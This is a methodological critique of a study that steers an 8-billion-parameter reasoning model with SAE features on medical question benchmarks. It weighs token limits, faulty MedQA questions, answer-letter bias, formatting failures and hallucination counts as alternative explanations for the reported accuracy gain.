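Evaluations usually set a maximum number of tokens per answer. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no final answer, and the software marks the question wrong. Liu and colleagues don't state a limit for the steered runs.

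*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers tested a 31-billion-parameter model on 217 pairs of similar maternal and child health cases, and counted a pair only if the model diagnosed both cases correctly. The model scored 53.5% when it answered directly and 45.2% when it could think for up to 3,000 tokens, so thinking appeared to lower accuracy. But 94 of the 434 thinking traces had ended without a usable answer. When the researchers had the model complete those answers, the score with thinking rose to 63.6%.

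In 75 of the 94 unfinished traces, the model had already stated a diagnosis, and in 67 of these it gave the same one when asked to finish. So in most of the unfinished traces, it had settled on an answer but failed to report it. A somewhat higher token limit would not have helped much, since only 8 of the 102 cases that had no answer after 2,000 tokens had one by 3,000.

Because steering lengthens traces, a token limit would probably affect strength 4 most. MedQA accuracy falls from 0.597 at strength 2 to 0.589 at strength 4, a difference of about 10 questions. If the model would have answered 60% of the cut-off questions correctly, 17 more unfinished traces at strength 4 than at strength 2 would account for the fall. Liu and colleagues use this decline as evidence against a length effect, but a token limit could have caused it.

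A token limit could also produce an accuracy gain. If the unsteered model sometimes repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, and steering happens to break the loop, more questions would get an answer. Accuracy would then rise even if the reasoning on all the other questions was no better. Liu and colleagues could test for both problems by publishing the token limit and the number of traces in each condition that ended without an answer.

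## Whether benchmark accuracy measures clinical reasoning

MedQA scores only the option a model picks, so a correct answer counts the same whether the model worked through the case, recognized a familiar pairing of symptoms and disease, remembered the question or guessed. Steering could therefore raise the score without improving the model's clinical reasoning. Some MedQA questions can't test reasoning at all because they are faulty.

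### Faulty questions in MedQA

OpenAI's o1 answered 63 of the 1,273 test questions incorrectly. Liu and colleagues looked up each of these in the exam question bank it came from. They found that 14 had lost a figure needed for the answer and 12 contained ambiguities that the question banks had since corrected. The remaining 37 were the genuine errors that they sorted into types. (It is a coincidence that steering also gained about 37 questions.)

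One of the questions with a missing figure describes a 72-year-old woman in intensive care with shortness of breath. The task is to identify the cause of her symptoms, and the text refers to a graph of the pressure and volume in her heart that "is shown" beside a normal one. The graph isn't in MedQA, and the text alone gives little basis for choosing between a leaking valve, a stiff ventricle and a weak one.

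An ambiguous question describes a 3-month-old with a heart murmur who has trouble breathing while feeding. The options include a missing piece of chromosome 22 and alcohol use during pregnancy. The question bank later added a typical sign of the chromosome defect, muscle spasms when someone takes the infant's blood pressure, but MedQA still has the old version.

Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 faulty questions. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, flagged six of them.

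The true number of faulty questions is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 missed. Some of the 1,210 questions it answered correctly may also be faulty. If o1 had guessed at random on every faulty question, it would have got a quarter of them right, so 26 misses would imply about 35 faulty questions. If it had used clues in the text to get half of them right, there would be about 52.

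A full count of flawed questions requires people to check every question, regardless of how the model answered. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a review in which American primary care physicians relabelled the whole MedQA test set to find questions with missing information, wrong answer keys or several defensible answers.

Liu and colleagues didn't audit the other two sets, which have no maintained question bank to compare against. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found problems in both. One MedMCQA question asks for the "screening area" for trachoma, an eye infection, but all four options are age groups.

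*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the answers to MedMCQA's official test are not public, so it used the development questions instead. If Liu and colleagues did the same, their MedMCQA result comes from at most 4,183 questions, not 6,150. On the full development set, their published test statistic would imply that about 31% of the answers flipped between conditions, which is much more plausible than the 46% implied by 6,150 questions.

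### Keeping the faulty questions in the steering test

Liu and colleagues left the 26 questions in the steering experiment on the grounds that they "affect all steering conditions equally". But steering can change the model's answers to them, and 26 questions is a lot compared with a gain of 37.

In the worst case, steering would have turned the answers to all 26 faulty questions from wrong to right, accounting for 70% of the gain, but this is very unlikely. At a flip rate of 25% to 30%, about seven of the 26 answers would change. If those changes were equally likely to go either way, they would typically shift the total by two or three questions, or about 0.2 points. With 52 faulty questions, the typical shift would be only about four questions.

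The faulty questions therefore probably explain little of the gain. They could also hide an improvement, because good reasoning about an ambiguous question can be marked wrong. One such question describes a 78-year-old woman with dementia who keeps losing things and has bacteria in her urine. According to Liu and colleagues, the wording in MedQA suggests a urinary infection that needs treatment, while the corrected version supports leaving her untreated. A model that reasoned well from the MedQA wording could therefore lose a point.

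The researchers could settle this by rescoring the existing answers without the 26 questions. They have already published the list, so they wouldn't need to run the model again.

### Higher scores without better reasoning

Steering could also raise accuracy by removing a bias toward one answer letter. Suppose the unsteered model's preference for B overrides its knowledge on 82 MedQA questions, and it gets a quarter of them right by luck. If steering removes the preference and the model then answers 70% of them correctly, it gains about 37 questions without knowing more medicine or reasoning better.

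Counting how often the model picks each letter in each condition would reveal a large shift. A stricter check is to shuffle the options and rerun both conditions. If the gain depends on the correct answer's position, it should shrink or disappear.

A second possibility is that steering changes how often the scoring software can find an answer. The software marks a question wrong if it finds no letter in the expected format, even when the response is complete. If 5% of the unsteered responses had no readable answer and the rest were right 59.8% of the time, the score would be 0.95 × 0.598, or 0.568, which is the published baseline. Steering that only made every answer readable would then raise accuracy to 0.598, a gain of 0.030, which is slightly more than the published gain.

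Formatting failures can affect scores far more than this. On Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, Cohere's Command R+ scores 2.65%, although random guessing would give about 25%. Vals AI notes that the model struggled with the required format and sometimes left out the answer letter. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 43.3% on the leaderboard, but every model Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on MedQA, including Maverick, scored at least 67.5%. The two evaluations used different questions and prompts, so formatting may not fully explain the gap, but a difference of at least 24 points is hard to attribute to medical ability.

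To check for this, researchers need to publish the share of readable answers in each condition. They should also compare accuracy on the questions that received a readable answer in both conditions.

On PubMedQA, a shift from "maybe" to "yes" could also raise accuracy. Jin and colleagues report that the correct answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the 1,000 questions with expert labels, "no" for 33.8% and "maybe" for 11.0%. On questions where the model has no idea, it would therefore be right about 11% of the time if it answered "maybe" and about 55% of the time if it answered "yes". Each switch from "maybe" to "yes" on such questions adds 0.44 correct answers on average, so 35 switches would produce the whole gain of 15 or 16 questions. Switching from "no" to "yes" on such a question adds only 0.21 on average, so the same gain would take more than 70 switches.

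It's unclear whether the unsteered model said "maybe" often enough for this to happen. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reports that the more accurate models in a similar task consistently avoided calling a treatment's effect uncertain. Steering might instead have made the model answer "maybe" more often, since "maybe" is one of the ten words that ReasonScore uses to select features. If those extra "maybe" answers were unwarranted, accuracy would have fallen.

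Researchers could count the answers in each condition and also report macro-F1, a second measure that Jin and colleagues recommend. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each of the three answers, giving them equal weight. A model that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of about 55% but a macro-F1 of about 24%. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy.

### Medical features and the choice of a letter

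A study of emergency triage provides evidence that choosing an answer letter can be partly separate from understanding a case. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 patient descriptions and asked them to recommend one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The models answered either with a letter or in their own words, and the patient descriptions were identical in both formats.

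The researchers identified three SAE features in each model that fired on medical text and rarely on other text. In at least 98% of case-feature pairs, the feature was most active within the patient description. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose a letter, none of these features was active in any of the 60 cases.

Other features were active at that point. In the two Gemma models, the features that fired most strongly on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of all features' direct contribution to the scores of the four answer letters. The researchers calculated this figure from the features' decoder directions and did not test it by intervening on the features, so it omits any effect that passes through later layers.

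The models may still have represented the medical information. A simple classifier could tell from the SAE activations on the case description whether the patient needed emergency care, scoring at least 0.95 in every model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it used the activations at the last token instead, the score fell to 0.87 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, 0.84 in the 12-billion-parameter one and 0.53 in Qwen3-8B. At least at the analyzed layer, much of the information about urgency was harder to read from the activations by the time the models answered.

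The answer format also affected the models' accuracy. The smaller Gemma chose the right level of care in 55.0% of cases with letters and 71.7% in free text. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reassigned the four recommendations to the letters in all 23 other possible ways, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%. In the original order, it had often chosen B, a doctor's visit within a few weeks, when the answer was C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It didn't keep choosing B after the shuffle, so these errors didn't come from a simple preference for that letter, as counting letters alone would have suggested.

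The larger Gemma showed the opposite effect, scoring 81.7% when it answered in letters and 71.7% in free text. It sometimes gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if blood pressure was above a certain level and to a clinic otherwise. A clinician considered this advice appropriate in three of the four clearest cases, but a multiple-choice test cannot represent such an answer.

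These results are relevant to the MedQA gain because steering adds the same vector at every token the model generates, including those in its answer. Steering could therefore affect how the model selects a letter as well as how it reasons about the patient. However, the triage models chose their letter immediately, while the steered model first wrote a long trace. If the trace already named the correct disease, finding its letter should have been fairly easy. The triage options also had a fixed meaning and order, unlike the MedQA options, so the same layout problem is less likely in MedQA.

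When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed or steered the features most closely tied to the answer format, at most 2 of the smaller Gemma's 60 answers changed. They treat SAE features as a way to observe medical content rather than a reliable way to control it.

### Replacing the correct option

A model that reasons through a question should still answer correctly when "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them, and the researchers tested six models on both versions of those 68.

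Accuracy fell for all six models, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 55 to 29. The article's text and table disagree about the drops for three of the other models. Liu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that benchmark scores reflect robust clinical reasoning.

The drop probably overstates how much the models rely on familiar answers, because the altered question is harder. A student who recognizes the right treatment can normally choose it without being certain about the other three options, but has to be confident enough to reject all three when it's missing. Models might also avoid "none" options because those are seldom correct in ordinary exams. Bedi and colleagues didn't test doctors on the same questions, so we don't know how much a competent person's accuracy would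 also drop.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, tested 14 models and had another model judge the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two largest drops were in models specialized in medicine. Answering without options is also harder, and some questions make little sense without them, so the 31-point drop doesn't mean that the models had guessed the answers to that share of the questions.

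They also tested for memorization by showing the models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four, though a model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive options. Accuracy stayed high on the questions the models couldn't reconstruct, so memorization alone is a poor explanation for high scores.

Both alterations would be useful tests of steering. If the steered model also did better without the correct option, or with no options at all, its accuracy gain would be less likely to come from a shift in how it picks letters. The 68 questions from Bedi and colleagues would be too few, since a gain of 2.9 points on them is only two more correct answers. Researchers would need to alter most of the MedQA test and have clinicians check the result.

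### Hallucinations in the reasoning

Besides accuracy, the medical study measured hallucinations (false claims) in the reasoning traces. GPT-5-mini counted them and rated the severity of each from 1 to 3.

| Hallucinations per trace | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.605 | 2.557 | 2.658 |
| MedMCQA | 2.200 | 2.378 | 2.163 |
| PubMedQA | 1.064 | 1.080 | 0.962 |

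On MedQA, the number of false claims hardly changed at strength 2, although accuracy rose by 2.9 points. On MedMCQA, false claims rose by 8%, or about 18 more per 100 traces. That increase was statistically significant (P = .008), but the gain in accuracy on MedMCQA was not.

The increase in false claims per trace may be partly due to length, because MedMCQA traces grew by 17% at strength 2. False claims per thousand tokens fell from 1.71 to 1.59. The number per trace also returned to about its original level at strength 4, so stronger steering didn't consistently lead to more errors. But a doctor reading a trace steered at strength 2 would still have had slightly more false claims to catch.

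These hallucination counts provide no independent evidence that the reasoning improved on MedQA, though reasoning can improve without reducing hallucinations. For example, a model could give the decisive symptom more weight and still misstate a drug's mechanism. The counts also suggest that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the text before it is accurate, since the average trace contained more than two false claims with or without steering.

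To validate the judge, Jialin Liu, a physician, reviewed 100 of the claims, drawn from all three datasets and different levels of severity. He agreed with the judge on 96 and thought the other four were borderline claims that it had flagged too readily. His severity ratings and the judge's correlated at 0.86.

This check measures precision, the share of flagged claims that were false. It doesn't measure how many false claims the judge missed, so Liu and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. The missed claims could affect the comparison. If the judge caught 80% of false claims in unsteered MedQA traces but only 70% in the longer steered ones, the true average counts would be about 3.3 and 3.7, and steering would have increased hallucinations by 12%.

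The judge may also have assessed traces for only some of the test questions. Liu and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every trace in one condition with every trace in the other and counts how often the first has the higher number. If the conditions don't differ, this count is about half of all pairs. Their count of 481,828 for MedQA therefore implies about 964,000 pairs, or about 980 traces per condition if the groups were equal in size. Their count for PubMedQA implies about 260 per condition. They don't explain how they selected these traces.

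### From an 8-billion-parameter model to stronger ones

The steered model scored 59.7% on MedQA, just below the 60% that human candidates need to pass. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran current models on the same 1,273 questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7%. Vals AI had stopped testing new models on MedQA by April 2026 because almost all recent ones scored above 95% in its evaluation.

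A small open model is still useful for testing whether steering can work. A well-controlled gain in accuracy would show that a model can have medical ability it doesn't fully use, and that steering can help it use more of that ability.

A stronger model may not have the same kind of unused ability. The steered model seems to underperform even for its size. Without steering, an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.6% in Vals AI's test and at least 67.5% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. Different prompts and questions could explain some of the gap, but the distilled model may also have trouble stating its answers or have lost some medical knowledge in training. If so, steering might be correcting a weakness that better models don't have.

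Faulty questions also account for a larger share of strong models' errors. They made up 41% of o1's errors on MedQA, but even if the small model missed all 26 faulty questions, they would make up only about 5% of its roughly 550 errors. However well a model reasons, it cannot reliably answer a question with a missing graph. MedQA's flaws are therefore a much more serious problem for measuring progress among strong models than for measuring the steering gain in the small model.

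Harder tests leave more room to see an effect. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.4% on MedQA but only 37.8% on the paper's own expert-level text questions. R1's weights are public, so researchers could train a new SAE on R1 and steer the model on those questions.
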